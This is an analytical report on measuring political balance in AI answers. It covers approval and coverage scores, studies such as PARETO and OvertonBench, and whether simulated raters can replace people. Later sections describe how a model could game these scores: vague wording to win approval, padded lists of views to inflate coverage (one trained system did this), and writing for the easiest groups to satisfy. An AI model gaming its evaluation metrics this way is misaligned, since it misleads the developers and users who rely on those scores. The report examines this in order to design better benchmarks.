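They measured how useful each kind of information was by how much it improved the model's predictions. The prediction error is the average of −log p over many ratings, where p is the probability the model gave to the rating a person actually chose. For example, if knowing someone's age raises p from 0.40 to 0.50, the error on that rating falls from 1.32 to 1 in base 2, so the information gained is 0.32 bits.

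Demographics generally improved predictions only slightly, and the gain was usually too small to distinguish from zero. People's other ratings helped most, and value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings in the four largest datasets. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted answers well and demographics predicted them better than value profiles did.

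The researchers also grouped people by value profile, without using their demographics. On OpinionQA, one group was mostly liberal and another almost entirely conservative. On a dataset about toxic language, the groups cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in how easily people took offence. Two groups preserved 60% of the useful information about the raters in the toxic language dataset and 51% in OpinionQA.

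These results favour grouping people by attitude, but other ratings from the same task have a built-in advantage because they reveal habits that no census category could capture, such as how often someone calls things offensive. Also, the two datasets most like the studies in this report were too small for firm conclusions, with about 8,000 ratings of chatbot replies in one and about 3,100 ratings from the Habermas Machine experiments in the other.

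The small demographic differences in PARETO's regression support the same conclusion. But the regression estimated one overall difference for each group. If women liked some types of answer more than men did and other types less, the differences could cancel out.

Groups can differ even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their answer. Suppose that 60% of one group approve of an answer and 50% of another do, and the groups are the same size. Without knowing anyone's group, you could guess "approve" every time and be right 55% of the time. Knowing each person's group would give you less than 0.01 bits of information about their response, and your accuracy would stay at 55%. Approval still differs by ten points between the groups, and the second group might reasonably want to know that.

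### Why not use data that already exists?

Opinion surveys cover far more people and countries than either study of model answers. OpinionQA dates from 2023, and the part that Sorensen and colleagues used contains answers from about 10,000 Americans. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extended the approach to other countries. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, researchers used it to compare the distribution of a model's multiple-choice answers with the distribution of people's. They found a bias towards Western views, and found that asking a model to represent a particular population could produce harmful stereotypes.

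The people in these surveys chose from fixed options and didn't rate free-text answers. If 60% of them favour stricter gun laws, we know roughly how large that side is, but not what its members would think of a paragraph that also makes their opponents' case. The surveys could supply better weights for weighted coverage if their options match the clusters.

Two other datasets do contain ratings of model answers. In PRISM, which supplied 45 of OvertonBench's questions, participants wrote their own questions and rated the replies. Almost every reply therefore has only one rater, which is too few to calculate an approval rate. PRISM also doesn't record people's positions on the issues, so researchers can't divide the raters into sides. Community Alignment, a newer dataset by Zhang and colleagues, contains no political prompts, according to Stray and colleagues.

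### What demographic groups are good for

Averaging scores by side of an issue can hide people whom an answer serves badly. Suppose 100 supporters of shifting police funding to social services give an answer an average score of 0.70. Twelve of them are Black, and their average is 0.45, while the other 88 average 0.73. The overall average makes the answer look popular with supporters, but the Black supporters lean slightly towards disapproval, perhaps because the answer argued for their side in terms they found insulting.

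Demographic groups also stay the same from one issue to the next, so researchers can combine a group's ratings across issues when each issue has only a few. In PARETO, a group that made up 12% of one side would supply about 11 readers for each type of answer on each issue. With the spread in ratings assumed earlier, the group's score on one issue would have a margin of error of about 0.17, which is too wide to be very useful. Combining all 20 issues would give about 220 readers and a margin of about 0.04. Researchers can't combine opponents of labor unions with opponents of abortion in the same way unless they first decide which political camp each belongs to.

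A low score from a demographic group doesn't make that group one side of the dispute, and many of its members may disagree with each other. Sorensen and colleagues add that people don't choose most of their demographic traits, so it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse. They still recommend collecting demographics to check for unequal treatment. PARETO already includes participants' positions, ratings and demographics, which are much of the data needed for such a check.

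## Can simulated raters stand in for people?

Human raters can be expensive or hard to reach. PARETO had trouble finding enough conservatives, and OvertonBench needed about 60 people for every question. A language model can produce any number of ratings in minutes, but in the tests so far, models predicted a person's ratings fairly well only when given that person's ratings of similar answers. With just a demographic profile, they did little better than guessing, and in opinion surveys they exaggerated the differences between groups that endorsement scores depend on.

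### Personas, histories and rubrics

A researcher who wants to know how a gun owner in Ohio would rate an answer about gun control could use a persona judge, a model told to play a described person. The prompt in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the model a gender, race, age and education level, and asks it to rate a chatbot's reply while imagining that it has these characteristics. The profile doesn't include whether the person owns a gun or wants stricter gun laws.

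A history-based judge gets information from a real person, such as her ratings of other answers, and predicts her next rating. Researchers can check its predictions one by one, which they can't do for an invented persona.

A rubric grader follows instructions such as "check whether both sides get arguments of similar depth" without simulating a person, much like the judges that match views to text. Its grade can help a developer find lopsided answers, but it doesn't estimate how the gun owner would react.

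### How well did models predict OvertonBench's ratings?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used their pilot study to find out what a model needs to know about a person. They tested four models on 250 ratings of felt representation. The table shows the range of results across the models.

| Information about the person | Exact rating predicted | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation | 22–28% | 0.94–1.38 |
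| Written opinion on the question | 27–35% | 0.94–1.05 |
| Ratings of seven other answers to the question | 40–59% | 0.54–0.78 |
| Those seven ratings and the written opinion | 35–54% | 0.64–0.89 |

Guessing at random among the five ratings would be right 20% of the time, so the demographic profiles were almost useless, even though they included politics. The person's other ratings helped far more. Adding the written opinion seemed to make predictions slightly worse, but 250 ratings are too few to be sure. On the full pilot data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 59% right with both kinds of information. It also did better than one of the experimenters, who had predicted 300 ratings by hand.

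The researchers then gave Gemini both kinds of information and had it predict the ratings on the main study's 15 political questions. Its average error was 0.66 points on the 5-point scale. Predicting each rating by averaging the person's seven other ratings and rounding to a whole number gave an average error of 0.70, only 0.04 points higher.

The simple average does so well because some people feel represented by most answers and others by few. If someone rated seven answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, the average is 3.57, so the prediction for the eighth rounds to 4 whatever that answer contains. Such predictions can't identify the better answer. If anything, they rank answers backwards, because the prediction for a person's favourite leaves out that answer's high rating. Yet they had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real ratings, compared with 0.66 for Gemini's predictions, so both correlations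 must come largely from differences between people. A judge can therefore score well on individual ratings without detecting differences between models' answers, which a benchmark has to do.

Before Gemini can predict one of a participant's ratings, researchers also have to recruit that person and collect seven of their other ratings on the same question. The savings come later, when researchers reuse the old ratings to score new models.

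### Where does the correlation of 0.88 come from?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced one model's human ratings with Gemini's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven models, and recalculated the coverage scores. They repeated this for each model and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and simulated scores. Because only one model's ratings were simulated at a time, this result doesn't show how closely Gemini's ranking would match the human one if all the ratings were simulated.

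Each run therefore compares two rankings that share seven human scores and differ only in one simulated score. Even if the judge were useless and placed the model with the simulated score at random, the average correlation would be 0.84. The paper doesn't specify how it calculated the correlation in each run, but replacing one score at a time in its published results gives about 0.89, so the 0.88 very probably came from this method.

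A more direct test compares all eight simulated scores with all eight human scores. The paper publishes both sets for the political questions.

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Simulated score | Simulated rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 | 1 |
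| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 62. With n = 8 models, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 · 62 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 372/504 ≈ 0.26.

This figure is a new calculation from the published scores and doesn't appear in the paper. Claude accounts for much of the disagreement, since Gemini moved it from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation for the other seven models is 0.68. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 would be compatible with 0.26. So the calculation doesn't prove that the judge is useless, though the 0.88 is still little evidence that it works.

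Poole-Dayan and colleagues also call the simulated scores very close to the human ones, with errors below 0.1 for every model except Claude. But the human scores range only from 0.219 to 0.358. The simulated scores are off by 0.046 on average, while giving all eight models the human average of 0.277 would reduce the average error to 0.033.

The researchers also checked whether Gemini predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. They found no clear difference by sex or ethnicity and a small one by political party, which explained about 0.15% of the variation in the size of errors. They call such disparities marginal. The model being rated explained a similarly small share, 0.2% to 0.3%, but Claude still ended up six places too high. Random errors mostly cancel out when researchers average ratings within a cluster, but a small error that is always in the same direction can push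 the cluster's average over the cut-off of 4.

The test for subgroups also measured only the size of errors, not their direction. If Gemini rated every answer 0.66 points too high for Democrats and 0.66 too low for Republicans, both parties would have the same average error, but the simulated gap between them would be wrong by 1.32 points.

### Screening models before a human study

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that developers use the simulated scores to narrow many candidate models to the best few, then test those with people. In their data, the simulated top two included one of the human top two, the top four included three of the human top four, and the top six included five of the human top six. Random choice would get 0.5, 2 and 4.5 right on average, so the simulated scores beat chance by at most one model.

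Human raters will also catch only some of the judge's screening mistakes, because they see the weak models it passes but not the good ones it rejects. If developers repeatedly train models and keep the versions that Gemini scores highest, they may select for whatever led it to overrate Claude.

The researchers used the same judge to score three newer models on the political questions. xAI's Grok-4 got 0.348, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. The paper lists these alongside scores for the original eight models that appear to come from human raters, since each is exactly 0.004 above the model's human score. Readers may therefore mistake the list for a ranking by a single method. GPT-5.1's score is 0.05 above the original eight's average human score, which is about the size of the judge's typical error, so it could easily be an average model. Gemini 3 Pro's low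 score is a little more informative, because the judge would have to be wrong by almost as much as it was for Claude for the model to be average.

### What happens when models answer opinion surveys?

Researchers have tested simulated people much more often on opinion surveys than on ratings of model answers. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 demographic profiles of Americans and called its answers "silicon samples". According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), GPT-3 could reproduce the direction of several differences in political attitudes. Later work found that simulated samples could match people's average answers but still be wrong about how people's characteristics affected those answers.

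*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a manuscript still under peer review, compares four models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a given demographic profile. The comparison used ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The American profiles included party and political views.

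On the American questions, the table correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers. The best language model only matched it, and a standard statistical model reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the language models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table when they had to give a single answer.

The models did much better at estimating how answers divide across the whole population, especially when asked for a probability for each option. But a simulated panel can get these totals right and still assign opinions to the wrong groups, so a study that checked only the totals could wrongly conclude that the simulation worked.

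Chen and colleagues measured this with the share of variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

η² is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, and it is 1 when everyone within each group answers alike and the groups differ. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to about 67% of the simulated variation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between groups on the American questions was 2.3 times the real one. Larger models' answers were no less stereotyped, and Sonnet's were more stereotyped than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

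Too little variation within groups can produce the same pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies in which simulated answers varied less than people's. It also describes research by Liu and colleagues in which models were less consistent when playing people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a conservative who is open to immigration. A study like PARETO needs such people because it groups raters by their position on each issue.

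Simulated raters may represent minorities least accurately. In a study that Hullman and colleagues also review, Wang and colleagues asked models to answer open questions as members of particular groups. The answers often resembled what outsiders expect of a group more than what its members say about themselves. In another project, the share of experiments whose main effects a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race or gender.

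Small changes in presentation also affect the predictions. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American questions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was run twice.

Simulated people's opinions may also be more consistent with one another than real people's are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several recent studies in which models gave overly consistent answers or failed to reproduce the correlations between real people's answers. If researchers built opinion clusters from simulated votes, they could get a few distinct groups and miss people with mixed positions.

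### Do people's own answers fix the problem?

The best results come from giving a model a lot of information about a particular person. In one project, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave a model the transcript of each interview. According to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), these simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey (GSS) 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Twin-2K-500* itself collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and used them to build a "digital twin" of each person.

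The twins correctly predicted 72% of withheld answers. That is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time. OvertonBench has no repeat ratings, so nobody knows how much of Gemini's 0.66-point error reflects people's own inconsistency. Asking 100 participants to rate the same answers again would provide an estimate.

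Giving the model a person's other survey answers also seems to reduce the loss of variety. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulations based on people's survey answers varied more than those based on demographics alone, on all four scales tested. They also captured some combined effects of several characteristics that the demographic simulations missed. However, the researchers withheld only the answer being predicted, so the model still had answers to closely related questions.

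Predicting a withheld answer is easier than predicting a reaction to something new. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Its own study compares how people from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset and their twins responded to entirely new studies. Predicting how someone will rate a new chatbot answer is similarly hard, since its style or argument may be unlike anything that person has rated before.

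### Can a panel of personas measure endorsement?

A developer could write four personas who own guns and four who support stricter gun laws, have a model rate an answer as each of them, and take the lower of the two group averages. Unlike the responses in a small survey, all eight ratings come from the same model. If that model wrongly gives low gun-owner ratings to any answer that mentions background checks, adding 40 more gun-owner personas will only repeat the mistake.

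The way researchers write personas can also predetermine the result. For their study of ambiguity, Dong and colleagues described how each persona thinks and what they value, without naming the group. When they added personas to a group, they varied the role, vocabulary and specific concerns but kept the same underlying stance. This helps separate differences in style from real disagreement between groups. In an endorsement study, though, it would leave out disagreement within each side, such as between a gun owner who accepts background checks and one who rejects every new law.

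Simulated ratings can be accurate on average and still give a misleading endorsement score. In this invented example, they are 0.05 too low for conservatives and 0.05 too high for liberals.

| | Conservatives | Liberals | Average of the two | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Simulated ratings | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

The overall average is exactly right, but the gap is more than three times too wide. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that low error doesn't guarantee a valid estimate if the errors are related to the characteristic under study. They cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased the result of an analysis by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

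They favour collecting some human ratings and using them to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected score = average simulated rating + average of (real rating − simulated rating),

where the second average covers only the people who gave real ratings. Suppose 1,000 simulated conservatives give an answer 0.74 on average. A random sample of 100 real conservatives give it 0.66, and the model's predictions for those same 100 average 0.75. The correction is −0.09, so the corrected score is 0.65.

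The benefit depends on how well the model predicts individual people's ratings. If simulated and real ratings have a correlation of r, the best version of this correction makes a sample of n people as informative as a sample of at most about n / (1 − r²). With r = 0.3, 100 people would be as informative as about 110. With r = 0.66, they would be as informative as about 177, but OvertonBench's judge needed seven other ratings from each person to reach a correlation of that size.

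### Anthropic's even-handedness test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses a rubric and doesn't simulate human raters. Researchers gave each model 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the two prompts in a pair made similar requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on whether they were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused to answer.

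On the first measure, called even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A high score means the grader found similar quality on both sides, so two equally one-sided essays could earn one.

When Anthropic checked the grades with other models, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs for even-handedness and with Opus on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Agreement is high partly because pass rates are high. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Notes published with Anthropic's code give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.76 between Sonnet and Opus. This is good consistency, but two models can make the same mistakes. Comparing their grades with those of people from both sides would better test whether the rubric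 captures what people consider fair.

The graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why, using a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded neutral but avoided the request, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude failed such pairs. What counts as "even-handed" therefore depends partly on the grader.

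Model raters can also agree closely on overall scores but much less on how those scores change. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three models grade the political leaning of answers. When the user revealed nothing, the models' grades had rank correlations of at least 0.91 with each other. For the shift in grades after the user revealed an identity and an opinion, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is slightly more balanced than the last one also needs to measure a change in scores.

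### Checks for a simulated panel

PARETO and OvertonBench contain human ratings against which researchers can test a panel now. Before anyone uses its scores for new answers, the panel should pass these checks:

1. Researchers simulate the ratings of every answer and compare a fully simulated ranking with the human one. They also report how well a random ranking would do on the same test.
2. The panel predicts ratings better than simple alternatives, such as the person's average rating of other answers or the average rating from that person's side.
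3. For each side and each type of answer, the simulated ratings are neither consistently too high nor too low. The gap between the sides and the variation within each side also match the human data.
4. Reversing the rating scale, rewording the personas or using a judge from another company doesn't change which answer wins.
5. The panel also passes on questions and answers that its model could not have seen in training. Both datasets are public, so a newer model may have learned from them, and a final test needs fresh human ratings.

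## When do the two kinds of score disagree?

Researchers can turn the same group scores into an endorsement score or a coverage score, whether the ratings come from people or from a model. The endorsement score might be the lowest group score, while coverage is the share of groups whose score reaches a cut-off. The two scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders, even with the same groups and rating question.

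### Opposite rankings from the same ratings

OvertonBench's cut-off is 4 on a 5-point scale, which is 0.75 on PARETO's 0-to-1 scale. Suppose three groups rate two answers about gun control.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Minimum | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2/3 |

Answer A has the higher minimum, even though B pleases two groups, because the minimum depends only on the lowest group score. Answer B has the higher coverage because A comes close with all three groups but pleases none of them. B's coverage would stay at 2/3 even if group 3's score for it fell from 0.30 to zero.

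The two scores can't contradict each other if either answer covers every group. An answer with full coverage has a lowest group score of at least 0.75, and any answer that misses a group has a lowest score below 0.75. A reversal like the one in the table therefore requires each answer to miss at least one group. This is normal in OvertonBench, where the models covered only about 39% of the groups.

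PARETO's averages provide a real example. The balanced answer scored 0.68 and 0.69 with the two sides, so at a cut-off of 0.75 it covers neither. GPT's argument for the liberal side scored 0.47 and 0.75, so it covers one side if the 0.75 wasn't rounded up. The one-sided argument would win on coverage by 1/2 to 0, and the balanced answer would win on the minimum by 0.68 to 0.47.

The cut-off does most of the work here. This is how the coverage of answers A and B changes as it rises:

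| Cut-off | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1/3 |

The minimum is the highest cut-off at which coverage is still 1, which is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. The table also contains the average group score, though less obviously. A group that gives an answer 0.70 counts as covered at 70% of the cut-offs between 0 and 1, so an answer's coverage averaged over all cut-offs equals its average group score (0.70 for A and 0.67 for B). If a study published coverage at every cut-off, readers could work out all three numbers and see whether the winner depends on the choice of 0.75.

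The groups also differ in number, with two sides per issue in PARETO and between 3 and 19 clusters on OvertonBench's political questions. Splitting a group can never raise the minimum, because at least one of the parts must score no higher than the whole group. The minimum becomes almost useless when groups are very small. On the question about gay conversion, 11 of the 13 clusters seem to have had one member each, so a single participant who felt "not at all" represented would reduce an answer's minimum to zero. Comparing the two scores on OvertonBench's data would first require merging the clusters into a few larger groups.

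### Does adding a view always raise coverage?

People also answer different questions in the two kinds of study. In PARETO, the main statement they respond to is "I approve of this AI response", while in OvertonBench they report how far their perspective is represented. Stray and colleagues argue that this creates different incentives. They say OvertonBench's score "always improves as more perspectives are added", whereas approval can fall because one group may dislike seeing another group's view and because longer answers are harder to read.

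When recall is scored by text matching, adding text to an answer normally doesn't lower it. Recall rises if the added text states a missing view, and otherwise it normally stays the same. The exception is when a judge is instructed to mark down views that are buried among others, because added text can then lower recall.

But OvertonBench doesn't use text matching for its main results. Its participants rate the whole answer, and a new paragraph can change how they feel about the rest. Suppose an answer makes only the case for stricter gun laws. Supporters give it an average of 4.2 for representation and opponents give it 2.4. The model then adds the opponents' case, and the average falls to 3.8 among supporters and rises to 3.7 among opponents.

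| Version | Supporters | Opponents | Coverage | Minimum (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Both sides | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.68 |

Here the added view lowers coverage and raises the minimum, the opposite of what Stray and colleagues' argument would suggest.

PARETO contains evidence that this could happen. One of its statements, "This AI response includes my view", is close to OvertonBench's question. Stray and colleagues report the same general pattern for all their statements, with each side giving its highest ratings to its own argument. If people had judged only whether their view was present, they should have rated a balanced answer about as highly, because it includes the views of both sides. Stray and colleagues also cite the "hostile media effect", a well-replicated finding that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased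 against them. The same tendency could make people feel less well represented by an answer that also includes their opponents' views.

The word limit complicates this, because each side's case was also shorter in the balanced answer. A cleaner experiment would keep one side's paragraph word for word, add the other side's paragraph below it, and ask half of the readers about approval and the other half about representation. Asking separate readers would also prevent people's answers to the first question from influencing their answers to the second.

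Ratings of approval, fairness and inclusion in PARETO correlated strongly despite the different wording of the statements. Stray and colleagues had expected this from research on news credibility, where readers' judgments of accuracy, fairness and completeness tend to correlate. The weakest correlations involved "This AI response is biased against my view", the only statement for which agreement is a bad sign. People often find such reversed statements harder to process, which may explain the weaker correlations.

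Strong correlations make it likely, but not certain, that the different questions would favour similar answers. Ratings of approval and fairness were closely correlated, but when people moved from an argument for their own side to the balanced answer, approval fell by 0.06 on average while agreement that the answer was fair hardly changed.

Correlations also don't show how high the ratings are. Participants agreed more readily that an answer was fair, or that it summarised the issue well, than that they approved of it. If every group's ratings are 0.05 higher under one wording than another, the answer with the highest minimum group score stays the same. But a group score of 0.72 becomes 0.77 and crosses the cut-off, so coverage may change a lot. It is therefore risky to compare coverage figures from studies that worded the question differently.

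### What the comparison with slant can tell us

The closest thing to a direct comparison between the two aims uses perceived political slant instead of an endorsement score. It draws on a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models from seven of the eight.

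Poole-Dayan and colleagues used these slant scores to compare coverage with perceived neutrality across seven models and found a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, had the highest coverage on the political questions but was the second most slanted model on Westwood and colleagues' leaderboard.

Seven models are too few to establish a trend. The 95% confidence interval around −0.41 runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. With so few models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to pass the usual significance test. The researchers also report a Kendall correlation of −0.24, which means that the model with higher coverage looked more slanted in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and more neutral in the other eight. If coverage and slant were unrelated,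 a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

The comparison also omits DeepSeek V3, which had the lowest coverage of the eight models on these questions. With so few points, adding one model could change the result noticeably.

Even a reliable correlation between models wouldn't show that an answer has to look more slanted to include more views. The models differ in many ways, such as tone and length, and any of these could affect both scores. A better test is to change one model's answers and see how both scores change. Westwood and colleagues did something like this when they prompted models to take a neutral stance. People found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. In Harrison's example about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people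 saw its answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from one of Google's models presented strong arguments from both sides. If that answer is typical of what the neutral prompt produces, the prompt reduced slant while adding views. Nobody measured the coverage of those answers, but the example suggests that an answer can be made less slanted and include more views at the same time, at least when the original answer is one-sided.

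Slant isn't approval, either, and OvertonBench's public data would allow a more relevant comparison. Researchers could group each answer's raters by their stance on the question, take the lowest group average, and compare it with the answer's coverage. That would give up to 480 answers (eight models on 60 questions). Answers to the same question aren't independent, but this is still much better than seven data points.

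### Can a model win approval by being vague?

A model could raise each kind of score through a different shortcut. For endorsement, the obvious shortcut is vagueness. "The government should regulate guns sensibly" might please both someone who wants to ban handguns and someone who wants to change nothing, because each can decide what "sensibly" means.

The study by Dong and colleagues, which found no significant link between ambiguity and the minimum in four Polis conversations, bears directly on this worry. Its ambiguity score is built up from particular cases. For the sentence about sensible regulation, one case might be a ban on semi-automatic rifles. Each rater says whether the text permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it, and the two replies are averaged into one judgment. If x is the average judgment across raters, from 0 (not permitted) to 1 (permitted), the disagreement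 on that case is

4x(1 − x).

The score for each case is 1 when the raters are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. If 90% of them say the text permits the ban, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. A text's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases. In the main analysis, language models invented the cases and rated them.

The researchers found no stable positive correlation between ambiguity and the minimum in any of the conversations, however strictly they excluded statements with few votes. They should have found one if vagueness helped a text win support on both sides. In the Austrian conversation about energy, more ambiguous statements tended to have somewhat lower minimums, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of these exclusion rules.

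The study could have missed a modest benefit from vagueness. The simulated ambiguity scores matched human ones only loosely (a correlation of 0.48), and errors of that size would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and cross-group approval to about 0.14. Even the largest of the four datasets had only 133 statements with enough votes, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.17. Such an effect is less likely to go undetected in all four datasets, so the study is still evidence against a large benefit.

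A more serious limitation is that these texts were machine translations of statements that participants wrote in Chinese and German to express their own opinions. Training a model to raise its endorsement score would test many phrasings and reinforce those that scored well, including kinds of vagueness that people rarely use.

Dong and colleagues also analysed model-written statements from 307 rounds of deliberation with the Habermas Machine. They kept the groups that included at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal under discussion. As statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more chose "slightly agree" or a neutral rating, while the share who disagreed changed only a little. The researchers conclude that vague statements made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. This fits the figures, but the analysis pools everyone's ratings,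 so it doesn't show directly whose enthusiasm fell. It also includes only the statements that won each round, so it omits vague drafts that a group rejected.

If the researchers' reading is right, vagueness would still improve a score based on the gap between the two sides. Suppose a vaguer text lowers one side's score from 0.85 to 0.75 and leaves the other's at 0.60. The minimum stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. This is another reason for maximum equal approval to consider only answers on the Pareto frontier. Approval rates have a different weakness. They count both "slightly agree" and "strongly agree" as approval, so everyone who strongly agreed with a text could shift to slightly agreeing without its rate falling.

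A bland answer can still win wide endorsement. "Every family deserves to feel safe" is fairly clear, and hardly anyone would object to it, but it contains almost nothing about gun laws. Some readers do mark answers down for being generic. Among PARETO participants who disliked an answer, 15% of those who had read a default answer and 18% of those who had read a balanced one complained that it was generic or canned. These groups are small, and the figures don't show how many other readers were content with a generic answer. Coverage is a useful check for blandness, because a matcher would find no view about gun laws in the sentence about families.

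### Long lists and easy groups

A model can inflate its coverage score by listing as many views as possible. This works best when coverage is scored by text matching, which usually counts a view even if it gets only half a sentence. One system described earlier was trained with a coverage reward, and its developers had to add points for distinct perspectives to stop it from padding its answers.

Human ratings should make this harder, since a person may not feel represented by one item in a long list. But there is little evidence on how people react to such lists, and PARETO's 150-word limit ruled them out. On OvertonBench's political questions, which had 9.6 clusters on average, the same limit would leave about 16 words for each view. For the question with 19 clusters, it would leave about eight, which is enough to name a position but hardly enough to defend it. Stray and colleagues conclude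 that only significant positions deserve space, and compare the problem to how Wikipedia's editors decide which views are too "fringe" to include. But a model has to decide immediately, for any question a user asks, without the debate that Wikipedia's editors can have over each article.

Human ratings also allow a less obvious shortcut, which is to write for the groups that are easiest to satisfy. Raising a group's average from 3.9 to 4 adds a whole view to an answer's coverage, but raising it from 1.5 to 3.9 adds nothing. Suppose three of five clusters support stricter gun laws in slightly different ways. A forceful argument for stricter laws could satisfy all three and score 0.6, while an answer that presented every group's view fairly might average 3.8 with all five and score zero. The minimum would reveal the problem, because at least one of the other groups would rate the forceful argument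 very low. Weighted coverage wouldn't help much if most participants belonged to the three clusters.

### Neither score checks the facts

An answer can do well on both scores and still be wrong. Suppose an answer claims that a background check law cut gun deaths in half, when studies found no clear effect. The claim may make supporters of stricter laws like the answer more. Opponents may object, but only if they know or suspect that the claim is false. If both sides already believe it, neither will object. The error doesn't change recall either, because a matcher only checks which views the answer includes.

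Stray and colleagues acknowledge that "approval is not synonymous with truth". They chose questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and they suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also expect their rule to favour accuracy, because a misleading argument for one side should annoy the other, and a weak one should disappoint the side it is meant to represent. The answer with the most approval from both sides should therefore make each case honestly and well. In support, they cite a study of crowdsourced fact-checking in which political motives helped more than they hindered.

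This is plausible when one side has both a reason to object and the knowledge to do so. It fails when an error suits both sides, or when checking a claim takes more effort than paid survey respondents have reason to make. Stray and colleagues leave this to future research. They note that to say their rule spreads true beliefs, we would also have to assume that accurate arguments are more persuasive.

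In PARETO's comments, 26% of people who liked a one-sided argument praised its accuracy or trustworthiness, compared with 24% for default answers and 13% for balanced ones. But the model wrote the one-sided arguments under instructions to state one side's claims as facts. Most people who liked such an argument probably agreed with it already, so their praise may reflect agreement more than knowledge. For every type of answer, only 4% to 6% of the people who disliked it complained about false claims. We can't tell from the comments whether the answers contained few errors or readers seldom noticed them.

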